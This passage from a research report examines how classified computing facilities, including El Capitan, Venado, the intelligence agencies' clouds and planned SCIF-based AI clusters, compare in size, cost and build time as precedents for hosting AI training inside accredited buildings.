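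The contract shows that a second ally was willing to hire an American company to provide computing for its intelligence agencies three years before Australia did. It is weak evidence about construction because the article does not give the number of sites or separate any building work from computing services, so the £1 billion cannot be divided among buildings.

The British Ministry of Defence later contracted for Google's air-gapped cloud. The customer chooses the site, so a government can reduce its reliance on a foreign company by putting the machines in a building it already owns and guards. It would still depend on the company for hardware, software and updates. If the building has enough power and cooling, the government would also avoid most of the wait for a new one. Australia's arrangement, in which a company builds new sites to a government's standard, is a closer precedent for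 AI developers, because they already build their own campuses.

### Why A$2 billion is not a building cost

The A$2 billion covers both construction and years of service. Marles described it as money to "establish and operate" the cloud, but the Canberra Times reported that A$2 billion was the cost of setting it up and that the running cost was unclear. The government's wording is more reliable because it comes from the minister responsible and the money is spread over a decade in the official release.

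Dividing A$2 billion by three gives A$667 million per site, which looks like a construction cost but isn't one. If the ten years began in mid-2024 and the cloud opens in mid-2027, the price includes about seven years of operation. Those years have to pay for electricity, guards, cleared staff, software, replacement servers and Amazon's profit. The split is not public, so the rates in this example are invented:

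| Assumed cost of service per year | Seven years of service | Left for three sites | Per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$100 million | A$700 million | A$1,300 million | A$433 million |
| A$200 million | A$1,400 million | A$600 million | A$200 million |

Even the last column would include the first servers and network equipment as well as the buildings, whereas the official figure for the Utah Data Center excludes the computers. The Australian price is also a minimum ("at least"), which adds to the uncertainty.

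The schedule is easier to use. The Australian government published a plan to bring three sites into service within three years of the announcement. That period includes at least some of the design, since the release says AWS will hire Australian businesses to "design and build" the cloud. Crews can work on the sites in parallel, so the schedule does not imply a year for each. It also leaves out the years of market testing before July 2024, which an AI company would need to count if it had to find a government sponsor first.

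## El Capitan and the classified supercomputers of the nuclear weapons laboratories

A cloud region divides its computers among many customers and several buildings, whereas training a large AI model uses thousands of chips in one place for a single calculation. The US nuclear weapons laboratories already do classified work on supercomputers that can run this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees the three laboratories: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories now rely on simulations to check that the warheads still work.

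The nuclear weapons laboratories' largest machine is El Capitan, at Livermore. In June 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) still described it as the world's fastest supercomputer.

### One machine with about 45,000 accelerators

El Capitan gets most of its speed from accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel and that AI developers also use for training. Its accelerator is AMD's MI300A, which combines a general-purpose processor and a graphics processor in one package with shared memory. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), Livermore's report on bringing the machine into service, names the chip but does not give the total number installed.

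El Capitan's speed gives an estimate of how many chips it has. According to Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025), the machine peaks at 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. AMD rates the MI300A at about 61 trillion per second, which implies roughly 45,000 chips. The usual figure for El Capitan's power draw is just under 30 megawatts during its ranking test, from the November 2024 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. An AI training campus can draw more than 30 times as much.

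The resemblance to AI training is closest in how the chips work together. In one test, the simulation code Miranda modeled a wind tunnel on 4,096 of the machine's nodes. Each node holds four accelerators, so about 16,000 chips worked on one problem. The laboratory's acceptance tests also included neural network software.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019) put the contract for El Capitan at $600 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray soon afterwards and finished the machine. Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* also gives $600 million as the cost of building it, which is probably the same contract value. That figure does not cover work on the building that houses the machine, which the laboratory paid for separately.

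| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Cray signs the contract, with delivery expected in late 2022 |
| June 2020 to May 2022 | Livermore enlarges the building's power and cooling |
| 2021 | The first small test systems arrive |
| March to May 2024 | HPE delivers and installs the compute blades |
| June 2024 | Administrators log in, and the first users follow on an open network |
| October 2024 | The laboratory accepts the machine |
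| March 2025 | The machine moves to classified work |

The compute hardware therefore arrived more than a year late. The building did not cause the delay, since it was ready nearly two years before the first blades were delivered. The finished machine's peak is almost twice the "more than 1.5 exaflops" announced in 2019, so part of the delay may have come from waiting for better chips. None of these documents lists security as a cause.

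### Testing in the open, then closing the doors

El Capitan spent its first nine months on an unclassified network. HPE's staff installed the hardware, the laboratory's administrators set up the software, and scientists then ran unclassified programs at large scale. According to LeGendre and Bertsch, this phase was meant to certify that the machine was ready for the classified environment. The hardware had to be complete, HPE had to finish its performance tests on site, and at least three unclassified programs had to run. Staff from all three weapons laboratories were to review the results.

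This order matters because a new machine of this size has many early failures, and repairs are much easier before it holds classified data. During the open phase, a vendor's engineers can work on it without clearances for nuclear weapons data, send error logs to their colleagues and return faulty parts to the factory. Afterwards, anyone who touches the machine needs a clearance or an escort, and a storage drive that has held classified data can't simply be sent back.

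Livermore had also started finding faults well before the main delivery. Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* describes five smaller systems the laboratory installed from 2021 onwards to test the hardware, system software and scientific programs. Bronis de Supinski, the computing center's chief technology officer, said that early hardware lets the staff "fix any issues ahead of the larger system deployment." One of the five, Hetchy, was to keep running so that staff could test updates before installing them on El Capitan. Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified companion, stayed open for ordinary science. Staff may be able to reproduce a fault from the classified machine on one of these systems and show it to the vendor there.

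The laboratory also reduced its dependence on the vendor by using its own operating system, a version of Linux that Livermore maintains for the weapons laboratories. Trent D'Hooge, the system software lead, told Auten and Epperly that this allowed Livermore to run El Capitan for at least ten years.

The changeover probably took no more than two weeks. In December 2024, senior Livermore officials told a reporter that they planned it for mid-March, according to Salem (2024), in *Wrap up*. LeGendre and Bertsch also date the move to March, and their chart of jobs run "before swing to SCF" (the laboratory's classified computing facility) ends on 16 March 2025.

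LeGendre and Bertsch do not describe what the staff checked or replaced, but the change itself would have required operators to cut every link to the open network, connect the machine to classified storage, and limit accounts to people cleared for the data. They would also want to remove anything an intruder might have left during the open months, most thoroughly by erasing the storage and reinstalling the software from a trusted copy. Two weeks is long enough for that work but very short for replacing hardware in thousands of nodes, so most of the chips that went into classified service had probably already run on the open network.

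The main weakness of this method is that reinstalling an operating system does not necessarily remove malicious code from firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that the laboratories' unclassified research systems are easier to reach than the air-gapped networks that hold weapons data. A machine that starts on the unclassified side is exposed to such attacks while it is there. Even after the machine moves behind the air gap, implanted code could corrupt or stop its work.

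An AI company could follow the same sequence by assembling a cluster, testing it with a public model and public data, letting the chip and network suppliers fix what breaks, and bringing in valuable weights only after restricting access. This order is also easier under ICD 705, because its rules for workers are looser before a SCIF opens than after. But the method suits a machine that arrives all at once. If a company opened a campus hall by hall, access to some halls would already be restricted while installers were still working in neighboring ones, and one training run might have to span them.

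### More power for an existing building

El Capitan needed more electricity and cooling than its building could supply, so Livermore upgraded the existing building's electrical and cooling systems through the Exascale Computing Facility Modernization project. NNSA (2022) reports that the project raised electrical capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts and more than doubled cooling capacity.

| Item | Before | After |
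|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity | 45 megawatts | 85 megawatts |
| Cooling capacity | About 12,900 tons (calculated) | 28,000 tons |
| Strength of the reinforced floor | 250 pounds per square foot | 500 pounds per square foot |
| Computer floor area | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A ton of cooling removes heat at the rate needed to melt a ton of ice in a day. The new total of 28,000 tons can remove about 98 megawatts of heat. The earlier figure is that total minus the 15,100 tons that Burns & McDonnell, the engineering firm that designed the upgrade, lists as added. The firm also describes changes to about 50,000 square feet of data center floor.

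Most of the construction took place outside. NNSA's *Supplement Analysis* (2017), an environmental review, describes a new substation on the site of a parking lot, a 55-foot cooling tower, and a pump house, all on about 3.5 acres that the laboratory had already developed. Pipes and cables would connect them to the building. Inside, crews had to strengthen the foundation and beams under part of the computer room. NNSA expected between 25 and 155 construction workers at a time, and 4,700 truck trips over two years. The new tower would use about 110 million gallons of water a year.

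Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the groundbreaking in June 2020 (*Exascale Computing Facility Modernization*, 2020), and NNSA approved the project's completion on 5 May 2022, about 23 months later. Auten and Epperly report that it finished on time and under its $100 million budget. That is less than $2.5 million per added megawatt, but the money paid for power, cooling and structural work in an existing building. Counting from the environmental review in December 2017, the project took almost four and a half years.

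Los Alamos faced a similar bill. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers, reported that the power and cooling work for the laboratory's Crossroads machine was projected in 2018 to cost around $100 million.

The electrical system can deliver 85 megawatts, and El Capitan uses well under half of that. The 2017 review forecast a peak draw of 64 megawatts for the building, and Burns & McDonnell expected the upgrade to serve a second exascale machine in 2028. The review's estimate of the building's average draw, 49 megawatts, is less reliable, because the review also forecasts 432,000 megawatt-hours a year for the entire Livermore site. That is also an average of 49 megawatts, which would leave nothing for the other buildings.

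A nearby federal transmission substation, with about 450 megawatts of capacity for the Livermore site, made it easy to supply power for the upgrade. A laboratory with such a connection can add 40 megawatts with a few new lines and transformers. A company on a new site would first have to wait for its utility to connect it.

### How the energy department protects Restricted Data

Much of what El Capitan computes is Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The law treats this information as classified from the moment it exists, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Laboratory employees need a Q clearance, the energy department's highest, to see Restricted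 Data classified as Secret.

ICD 705 covers only SCI, so a computer that holds secret Restricted Data does not have to be in a SCIF. The energy department has its own orders on physical protection, which divide a site into nested security areas. An outer area protects government property. Inside it, a "limited area" holds classified work behind a barrier. Guards or automated gates check the clearance of everyone who enters, and uncleared visitors need an escort. Classified material that is not kept in a safe belongs in a vault or a vault-type room, a locked and alarmed space within the limited area. Stricter areas protect plutonium and enriched uranium.

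The two systems differ most in where protection starts. Under ICD 705, protection starts at the wall of the room, and security in depth is optional inside the United States. The energy department starts with the site, so a computing building already has fences and checkpoints around it before anyone designs the computer room. Both systems require a locked, alarmed space for classified material left in the open.

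Guarding also differs. ICD 705 limits how long a response force may take to reach a SCIF, but does not require the SCIF to have its own. The weapons laboratories have armed guards on site at all times, partly to protect nuclear materials, so a supercomputer there is protected by a force the laboratory would need anyway. An isolated commercial campus would have to pay for its own force or find another one close enough to respond in time.

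Approval is also simpler at a laboratory. At Livermore and Los Alamos, a contractor runs the site and writes its security plans, and federal officials at the department approve them. The department owns the land, pays for the computer and controls the information, so nobody has to find a sponsor, as a company that wants a SCIF must, though the officials may be less independent. The computer needs its own authorization, separate from approval of the site, as it would in a SCIF. The laboratories also have SCIFs for intelligence work, which follow ICD 705.

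### OpenAI's weights on Venado

Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, also moved from open to classified work and then ran a commercial AI model. Its ribbon-cutting took place on 15 April 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, 2024). The machine has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which include an accelerator, and 920 processor-only chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Press reports that give 3,480 chips have added the two together. Researchers spent its first year on unclassified work, including materials science and disease treatment.

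When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its partnership with OpenAI, it said that Venado would move to a classified network that Livermore and Sandia would share. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company planned to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model. Carrying the weights in person avoided sending them over a network. But someone with access could carry a model out the same way, so searches at the door and control of storage drives matter as much as thick walls.

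It is unclear exactly when Venado became classified. The laboratory wrote on 28 August 2025 that the move had happened "earlier this year", while Vox puts it in August. If Vox is right, OpenAI's weights may have spent up to three months on a machine still used for unclassified science. If the move came before May, they went straight onto a classified network. The laboratory's wording slightly favors a date some months before August, but Vox's reporter visited the site and interviewed the head of its computing center.

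Venado shows that a leading AI company was willing to put a copy of its weights inside a government facility, and that the government was willing to run the model beside nuclear weapons data. Both are useful precedents, though the laboratory ran a finished model rather than training one. The arrangement also did little to protect o3 from theft, because OpenAI's other copies stayed where they were. Since 2024, cloud companies have also put AI clusters into accredited data centers for agencies that want commercial models near their secret data.

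Vox reports that the move cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado, and that this was a major reason for ordering two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. HPE will build both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that full deployment is due in 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision, and that a first Vera Rubin server was to reach the laboratory in summer 2026 for evaluation. An AI company would face the same choice. Few would air-gap a campus that customers still depended on, so they would need separate machines for public service.

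### A commercial cloud for weapons data

The laboratories built their classified computing around machines on their own land. The cloud environment that NNSA announced with AWS on 30 June 2026 departs from this approach. It is the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, which presumably means that one approval covers every site in the weapons complex. NNSA expects to use it for product design, simulation and data analysis. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

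NNSA did not disclose the cloud's size, cost or location, so it is unclear whether the Energy Department approved a building that Amazon owns or Amazon installed its equipment on government land, as it did for the CIA. The difference matters to AI developers because only the first would show that the department accepts a company's own building for weapons data.

The agency still uses its own data centers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports the launch of the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment that the weapons sites share to speed up design work. Livermore is its primary data center. The hub and the Amazon cloud have overlapping purposes, and neither announcement covers how the agency will divide work between them.

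## AI clusters inside classified clouds, 2024 to 2026

Commercial AI models run inside classified computing facilities. Los Alamos installed OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer in 2025, and cloud companies have supplied models to intelligence agencies and the military since 2024. Much less is publicly known about the chips those models run on, and no company or agency has announced that it trained a large model from scratch in an accredited building.

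Running a finished model, or inference, is much easier to fit into a secure room than training one. Each copy of a model needs anything from one server to a few racks and works independently, so an agency can spread copies across buildings. Training from scratch uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller, specialized dataset, falls in between and usually takes a small fraction of the original training's computing.

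| Project | Latest known status | Running models | Training models | Disclosed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service | Live in May 2024 | Yes | No evidence | None |
| Pentagon agreements with eight companies | Some of the companies' models in use by September 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Pentagon plan to train on classified data | Reported in March 2026 | Not the purpose | Planned, from copies of existing models | None |
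| CoreWeave and Leidos | Planned in July 2026, final agreements unsigned | Planned | Planned | None |
| Amazon's government expansion | Planned, start of construction unconfirmed | Planned | Planned | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, partly unclassified |
| Amazon and Nvidia's government "AI factories" | Planned in August 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | 100,000 chips |

### GPT-4 without the internet

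Microsoft announced the first of these services on 7 May 2024, a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies that ran in a cloud cut off from the internet. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the year before. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, described the air gap to reporters (Fortune, 2024). Most chatbots at the time depended on cloud services that agencies could not reach from a classified network, and the agencies worried that secrets typed into a chatbot would leak.

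Chappell made clear that the service was for running the model. "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking," he said, as quoted by Quartz (2024). A model that kept learning from its users could repeat one analyst's secrets to another who was not approved to see them. Keeping the weights fixed avoids that problem and means the machines never have to do any training.

Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4 project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to McKay in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*. It therefore began around November 2022, some months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft probably installed the service in one of its top secret regions, which had been open since August 2021. If so, the building was already approved when the project began, and most of the 18 months went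 to work on software and chips.

Microsoft may have moved the Iowa machine itself behind the air gap, or may have used it only to develop and test the isolated version. McKay's wording fits either reading. If Microsoft moved the machine, this would be a rare case of a company converting a commercial AI cluster to classified use, and a much better precedent for an AI campus than the service alone. The service is good evidence that a leading model can run in a top secret cloud, but it provides almost none about the deployment's size, because the number of chips and their power draw are not public.

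### Eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a broader program on 1 May 2026. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 (secret) and 7 (more highly classified): SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven.

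Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, develop models, while Nvidia mainly makes chips. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle already had classified cloud regions, so the other companies' models would most naturally run there, although the department did not specify this.

According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. Breaking Defense also describes the companies' AI as "now approved" for the two levels, which goes further than the official text. The department announced agreements to deploy, which do not authorize a system or accredit a building.

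The official announcement lists 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents, but these figures are all for GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. They don't show how much AI computing the classified networks have. Two months later, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) raised the issue of how little the department had told Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

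The Pentagon's effort to replace Anthropic's Claude is the best evidence that commercial models are in real use on classified networks. Claude had been running on those networks as part of Maven, a military data analysis system built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models available for all lawful purposes, so it rejected the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. The two are now in court.

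Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to finish by the end of the month. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. His comparison of the models deserves little weight because he is a party to the dispute, but it is good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were running on Maven.

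The switch took months, far too little time to design, build and accredit data centers for the new models, so the department must have relied mostly on space and equipment that it or its suppliers already had. This is possible because approved buildings can stay in use after the models inside them are replaced, and models from different developers can often run on the same kinds of chips. The new software still had to pass its own review.

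The dispute also shows a risk for any AI company that wants an accredited campus, which would need a government sponsor. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over contract terms unrelated to physical security. A company whose main training site depended on a sponsor would have more to lose in a similar dispute.

### A shortage of suitable rooms

The number of AI chips on classified networks is secret, but there are signs that the agencies have fewer than they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the worldwide shortage of top chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which in past years had not set aside enough money to build facilities adequate for the newest chips. The agencies run their classified models mainly on AWS.

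A classified hall built for ordinary cloud servers in 2014 or 2021 would need new wiring and cooling pipes, as well as money for chips, to run AI clusters. A rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and usually needs liquid cooling. Adding the wiring and pipes to a SCIF that is already in use brings in the stricter rules for renovation. Livermore's upgrade for El Capitan involved similar work and took nearly two years on a site with ample power.

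The shortage suggests that the accredited space in use today is small and poorly suited to AI, which weakens existing regions as precedents for an AI campus. But it also gives the agencies a reason to sponsor new buildings designed for AI.

### Plans to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. The magazine's source was a US defense official speaking on background, and the Pentagon did not comment, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks.

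The work would take place in a data center accredited for classified projects, where staff would pair a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The department would still own the data, and company employees with the right clearance would see it only in rare cases. The department planned to test the models' performance on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before using classified data. According to MIT Technology Review, as reported by The Decoder, this was the first known sign that developers of large language models could train directly on classified data. Earlier contracts covered only older models for analyzing images, and data that anyone could buy.

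The Pentagon's plan amounts to fine-tuning, since it starts from a copy of an existing model. The company would still do the expensive original training on its own campus. The fine-tuning could need little enough computing to fit in an ordinary accredited hall, so carrying out the plan would not show that a SCIF can hold a campus-sized cluster.

Training a model on intelligence reports would create a new kind of classified object, because the model can absorb their contents and a user may be able to extract them with the right questions. Because the government owns the data, officials would presumably treat the adapted weights as classified even though the original weights belong to a company. The company could then never use the adapted copy in its public service. To build on what the model learned, a developer would have to work inside the accredited facility, where its staff would need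 clearances. If this happened with every new generation of models, it could become a reason to do more training inside such facilities, but nothing in the reported plan goes that far.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave rents large clusters of AI chips to companies that train models. On 30 July 2026, it announced a plan with Leidos, a defense contractor with more than 50,000 employees, to offer the same service inside SCIFs. The companies' joint release describes putting CoreWeave's cloud platform, with its own computing infrastructure, networking and storage, into "SCIF-accredited data centers" for intelligence and defense agencies (CoreWeave, 2026).

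The companies list "training and inference workloads" in their plan and intend to offer secure environments for training, fine-tuning, evaluating and deploying models. By explicitly including training, the plan goes further than the Pentagon's May agreements. CoreWeave builds clusters that AI companies use for training, so a CoreWeave cluster in a SCIF would probably suit training better than the general-purpose cloud regions do.

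The companies do not say who will own the data centers. "SCIF-accredited" could mean existing rooms held by agencies, Leidos or a landlord, or new ones. If CoreWeave moves into existing SCIFs, it faces the same power and cooling problem as the agencies. New SCIFs would need a sponsor, and the companies have not named one.

The release is also vague about who is responsible for approval. It says Leidos will lead "secure architecture accreditation support". The word "architecture" suggests authorizing the computer system more than approving the building, and "support" suggests that Leidos will prepare evidence for officials at the customer agency. Leidos has experience with classified work, which CoreWeave, founded in 2017 and new to the federal market, mostly lacks.

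The companies gave no power figure or opening date. They wrote that the amount of computing will depend on the agencies' needs and what Congress funds. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), CoreWeave wrote in its filing that the arrangement depends on definitive agreements that the companies had not yet signed.

The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny beside CoreWeave's commercial business, which passed one gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026. This is plausible because agencies pay from annual budgets, while a few AI companies sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. The outlet's argument that the limit is clearance, not chips, is too simple, given the Inquirer's report of a chip shortage. But both accounts point to a lack of accredited rooms for modern AI hardware.

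### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Only Amazon's plan approaches the scale of a training campus. In the fall of 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The investment would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across the AWS Top Secret, AWS Secret and AWS GovCloud regions. Construction was due to start in 2026.

Under the plan, Amazon promised customers SageMaker for training and customizing models and Bedrock for running them. It also promised both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's. The listed models included Amazon's Nova, open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic a few months later, so at least one large customer will no longer want Claude.

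Much of the detail that would make the plan a precedent is missing. Amazon did not give locations or a detailed construction schedule, as MeriTalk noted at the time. It also did not publish:

- how the 1.3 gigawatts divide among the three groups of regions
- whether the figure counts only IT load or the whole site's demand
- how many buildings there will be, and how large the biggest will be
- whether agencies have agreed to sponsor any of the buildings

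The division of the new capacity matters most because GovCloud is unclassified. Amazon opened it in 2011 for government work with special security and compliance needs, and Amazon's timeline treats GovCloud as the unclassified tier below Secret and Top Secret. GovCloud's buildings do not have to be SCIFs. Amazon counts unclassified as a level when it describes the new capacity as spanning "all classification levels".

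There are reasons to expect GovCloud to get a large share. Amazon counts more than 11,000 government agencies as customers, and few of them handle classified information. Several of the uses Amazon advertised, such as healthcare and energy research, are mostly unclassified. GovCloud capacity is also quicker to build and easier to staff because it doesn't need SCIF accreditation. There is no basis for assuming an even split, which would give each group about 430 megawatts.

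In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans to build "AI factories" for the government with 100,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. All of this capacity would be for classified work at Impact Level 6 and above. Amazon did not specify the GPU model. If each GPU draws 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding processors and network equipment, the total IT load would be 150 to 300 megawatts.

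If the August project's GPUs are part of the earlier plan, they would account for 12 to 23 percent of its 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon has not said whether they are. The classified share could be higher, because Trainium chips would add to it. Either way, the project is a small part of Amazon's business. The company plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028, twenty times the government's number.

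Even 100,000 GPUs would not necessarily require a large accredited building. AWS has two secret and two top secret regions. If the GPUs were spread evenly across all four, they would draw about 38 to 75 megawatts in each, close to the 60 megawatts that the NSA planned for its computing center at Fort Meade. If they were all on one site, they would need two and a half to five times the power planned for Fort Meade and form a cluster with more than twice as many chips as El Capitan. That would be a real step toward a classified training campus. The term "AI factory" may imply that the GPUs will be together, but companies use it loosely, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia described the layout.

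### Whether construction has begun

Amazon had said it would break ground on its $50 billion expansion in 2026, but as of early October there was no confirmation that it had. In a June 2026 summary of its Washington summit, Amazon mentioned the expansion only as something it had announced the previous fall. Its August announcement with Nvidia still described plans, and gave a date for the worldwide GPUs but not for the government's.

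The lack of public announcements is weak evidence that construction has not started. Amazon announced its second secret region only a few months before it opened, and it has never disclosed the exact sites of its top secret regions. A company that treats locations as sensitive has good reason not to hold a public groundbreaking.

Local records could reveal more, but they would be difficult to tie to this plan. Large data centers need building permits and usually air-quality permits for their backup generators, and a load of hundreds of megawatts has to be arranged with a utility, often through public filings. However, Amazon builds many commercial data centers, sometimes through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and their permits do not have to identify the government as the customer. GovCloud halls would also look the same from outside as commercial ones. A permit for a site with an unusually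 heavy perimeter, or near an existing classified region, would be suggestive but not proof.

Officials approve a SCIF's design before construction begins, so groundbreaking on a top secret hall with hundreds of megawatts would be meaningful evidence that an agency had agreed to sponsor a SCIF of that size and that an official had accepted its design. Groundbreaking on a GovCloud hall would not be evidence of either.

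Until then, the $50 billion and the 100,000 GPUs are evidence of intent. That intent is worth taking seriously because Amazon has opened every classified region it announced, has a permanent accreditation team and is putting up its own money. The agencies also appear to be short of the kind of capacity it plans to build. But "up to $50 billion" sets no minimum, and some agencies are slow to move to the cloud. Amazon said in June that many intelligence workloads had yet to reach its cloud, and it offered agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to encourage them to move. Agencies may want AI much more than they want to move old databases, but Amazon has not published any commitments from them to use the new capacity.

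An opening announcement would also not be enough to show that the government had accredited an AI cluster at campus scale, since the announcements of earlier classified regions did not include power figures. The public would need confirmation from the company or an agency that the site was accredited, and a power figure for the same site, which might have to come from a utility.

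## Size, cost and build time compared

Of the facilities described so far, only the NSA's Utah and Fort Meade centers have public figures for all three of power, floor area and building cost. A blank cell in the table means no figure is public. The table omits Microsoft's and Oracle's classified regions and Britain's intelligence cloud because almost every cell in their rows would be blank.

| Facility | Power | Computer floor (sq ft) | Total area (sq ft) | Capital cost | Months to service | Months late | Quality of the figures |
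|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's top secret region for the CIA | | | | | 17½ from award | 3 to 4½, from litigation | Award date official, opening reported, delay estimated |
| Utah Data Center | 65 MW IT load, planned | 100,000 | 1.2 million | $1.25 billion contract; $1.5 billion reported | 40 from groundbreaking | 7 (first unit 12) | Power, areas and contract official; completion reported |
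| Fort Meade computing center | 60 MW IT load, planned | 70,000 | 570,000 | $861 million | 32 to 43 from start of work | Up to 12 | Power and cost official budget figures; areas from contractors; opening year a forecast |
| El Capitan, computer only | Just under 30 MW | | | $600 million | 67 from contract to classified use | More than 12 | Cost and dates official; power from a ranking test |
| Livermore building upgrade | 40 MW added, to 85 MW | 50,000 altered | | Under $100 million | 23 from groundbreaking | 0 | Official, except floor area from the engineers |
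| Australia's three sites | | | | | About 36, planned | | Schedule official |
| Amazon's US government expansion | Nearly 1,300 MW, partly unclassified | | | Up to $50 billion | | | Official plan |

The CIA and Australian clouds have no published capital cost because their published prices are for services. The Utah and Fort Meade sums paid for the buildings but not the computers in them, while El Capitan's paid only for the computer. The power figures aren't directly comparable either, because Livermore's 85 megawatts supplies the whole building, including cooling, whereas the NSA's figures are for IT load.

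### Cost per megawatt

The Utah Data Center cost about $23 million per megawatt and $15,000 per square foot of computer floor, based on its 65 megawatts and the $1.5 billion that KSL reported. Using the official construction contract of $1.25 billion instead lowers those figures to $19 million and $12,500. Fort Meade's budget works out to $14 million per megawatt and $12,300 per square foot.

Those costs are in early-2010s dollars. Since 2012, the middle of Utah's construction, US consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 percent and building costs by perhaps 80 percent. For Fort Meade, which the NSA built slightly later, the increases are nearer 40 and 65 percent. These percentages are rounded estimates, so the 2026 figures are ranges.

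| Building, without computers | Per megawatt, original dollars | Per megawatt, 2026 dollars | Per sq ft of computer floor, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, reported cost | $23 million | $33 million to $42 million | $22,000 to $27,000 |
| Utah, main contract | $19 million | $28 million to $35 million | $18,000 to $23,000 |
| Fort Meade, budget | $14 million | $20 million to $24 million | $17,000 to $20,000 |

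Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organization estimates the power and cost of commercial AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion, or $12 million per megawatt, for the facility, land and utility works. In 2026 dollars, Utah cost 2.3 to 3.5 times that $12 million per megawatt, and Fort Meade 1.7 to 2 times.

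Utah's cost per megawatt depends heavily on what the 65-megawatt figure covers. If the $1.25 billion contract equipped only the first phase's 30 megawatts, each working megawatt cost $42 million before adjusting for inflation. If 65 megawatts was the whole center's demand, as in an NPR report carried by LAist, the computers would get only 46 to 54 megawatts, based on Epoch's assumption that a site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT load at peak. The comparisons below follow the official budget request and treat 65 megawatts as IT load, but Fort Meade's figure is less ambiguous.

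### Whether Amazon's $50 billion includes chips

Amazon's plan comes to about $38 million per megawatt, which almost certainly includes chips. That is within about 1 percent of Epoch's average for a commercial campus with chips installed. At Epoch's price for buildings alone, the planned 1.3 gigawatts would cost less than $16 billion.

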